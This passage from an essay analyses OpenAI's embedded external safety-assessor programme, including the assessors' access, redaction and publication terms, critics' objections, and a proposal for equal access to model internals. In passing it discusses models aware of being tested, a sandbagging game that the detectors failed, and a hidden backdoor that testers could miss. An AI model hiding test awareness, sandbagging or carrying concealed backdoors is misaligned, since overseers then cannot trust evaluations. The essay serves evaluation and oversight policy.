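A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. An assessor who can run their own code on a checkpoint can record every neuron, but sampling alone gives only text. Apollo Research will also receive tools and computing power for independent tests, and Transluce may use some of its own tools, so either might do some internal analysis. But Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to study model internals.

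Goodfire is also the least like an independent auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although it plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, as staff tried to understand the security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition, and Anthropic is one of its investors, so it has some independence from OpenAI. Still, helping OpenAI debug its training runs is a different job from telling the public whether the models are safe.

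The other assessors have more specific public duties. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. Transluce has six weeks from early December, takes no payment, and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

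Who decides what the public learns? OpenAI's sample contracts from 2025 required written approval before any publication and treated all outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The new terms are better for the assessors, but OpenAI keeps considerable control:

- **Redactions:** OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar requests. Both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.
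- **Conversations with staff:** Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.
- **Internal models:** Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

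The restriction on internal models is the most serious, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found something alarming in a similar model, the committee would know but the public might not. Short delays are easier to justify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers usually allow software companies the same, and such a delay does the public little harm if it has a fixed end.

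Critics argue that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow remits, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

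The critics are clearly right about the wording of the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An OpenAI employee who studies model internals can presumably record activations, so employee-like access would include neuron states for any assessor who needed them. The terms also fall short of the continuous assessments that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends. But the assessors will see training records and unreleased models that outside testers have rarely seen, and no law required OpenAI to give them this access. Mowshowitz largely agrees, welcoming the programme but insisting that it does not fulfil the pledge.

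Anthropic's programme is harder to judge because NPR gives details of OpenAI's arrangements but reports only that Anthropic said it would set up its own. Anthropic has published far more than most developers about the activations of its own models, including the experiments that suppressed Claude's awareness of being tested. Outsiders cannot repeat those experiments on Claude without Anthropic's help, so for now they have to rely on the company's own account of the results.

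### Equal access

Apollo Research and AVERI propose that if a company used a certain kind of access in its own safety tests, its outside evaluators should get equivalent access, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Their main argument is that Anthropic used activations and steering to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, so outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

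Developers could provide equivalent access without sharing raw activations. Apollo and AVERI also ask for "steerable endpoints", where the developer suppresses the model's awareness of tests and the evaluator sends prompts as usual. The evaluator would see only text, so the developer would reveal very little. But the evaluator would have to trust the developer to steer the model correctly, and steering may leave much of the model's unspoken awareness in place, as it seemed to in Opus 4.6.

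Some of the supporting claims are too strong. Apollo and AVERI write that evaluators must assume that models are always aware of tests and that this awareness materially affects every black-box result. Anthropic's suppression experiments do not support so broad a claim, since several kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed in them. Apollo and AVERI also write that activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs. This is plausible, but Haselhorst and colleagues hid a weakened backdoor well enough that a tester might have missed it. Apollo Research sells its expertise in this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the outcome.

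Outsiders would have a case for equal access even if internal tools found no more faults than good prompts do, because they need those tools to check a company's statements about its own model's internal states. If a system card reports how often unspoken awareness appeared, for example, nobody can test the figure by chatting with the model.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the opposing point in its title, and asks how to ensure that the new access produces useful results. For example, the blue team in the sandbagging game had the weights and still did no better than chance. A report that "we examined the model's activations and found no deception" could therefore reassure the public without good reason, which would benefit the developer.

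For such a report to count as evidence, the evaluators need to know how often their detector fails on that model. They could measure this by planting a known fault in a copy of the model, checking whether the detector finds it, and counting false alarms on ordinary prompts. To do this, they must be able to train the copy as well as read its activations. Apollo and AVERI include fine-tuning in the minimum access they ask for, so their proposal would allow this test.
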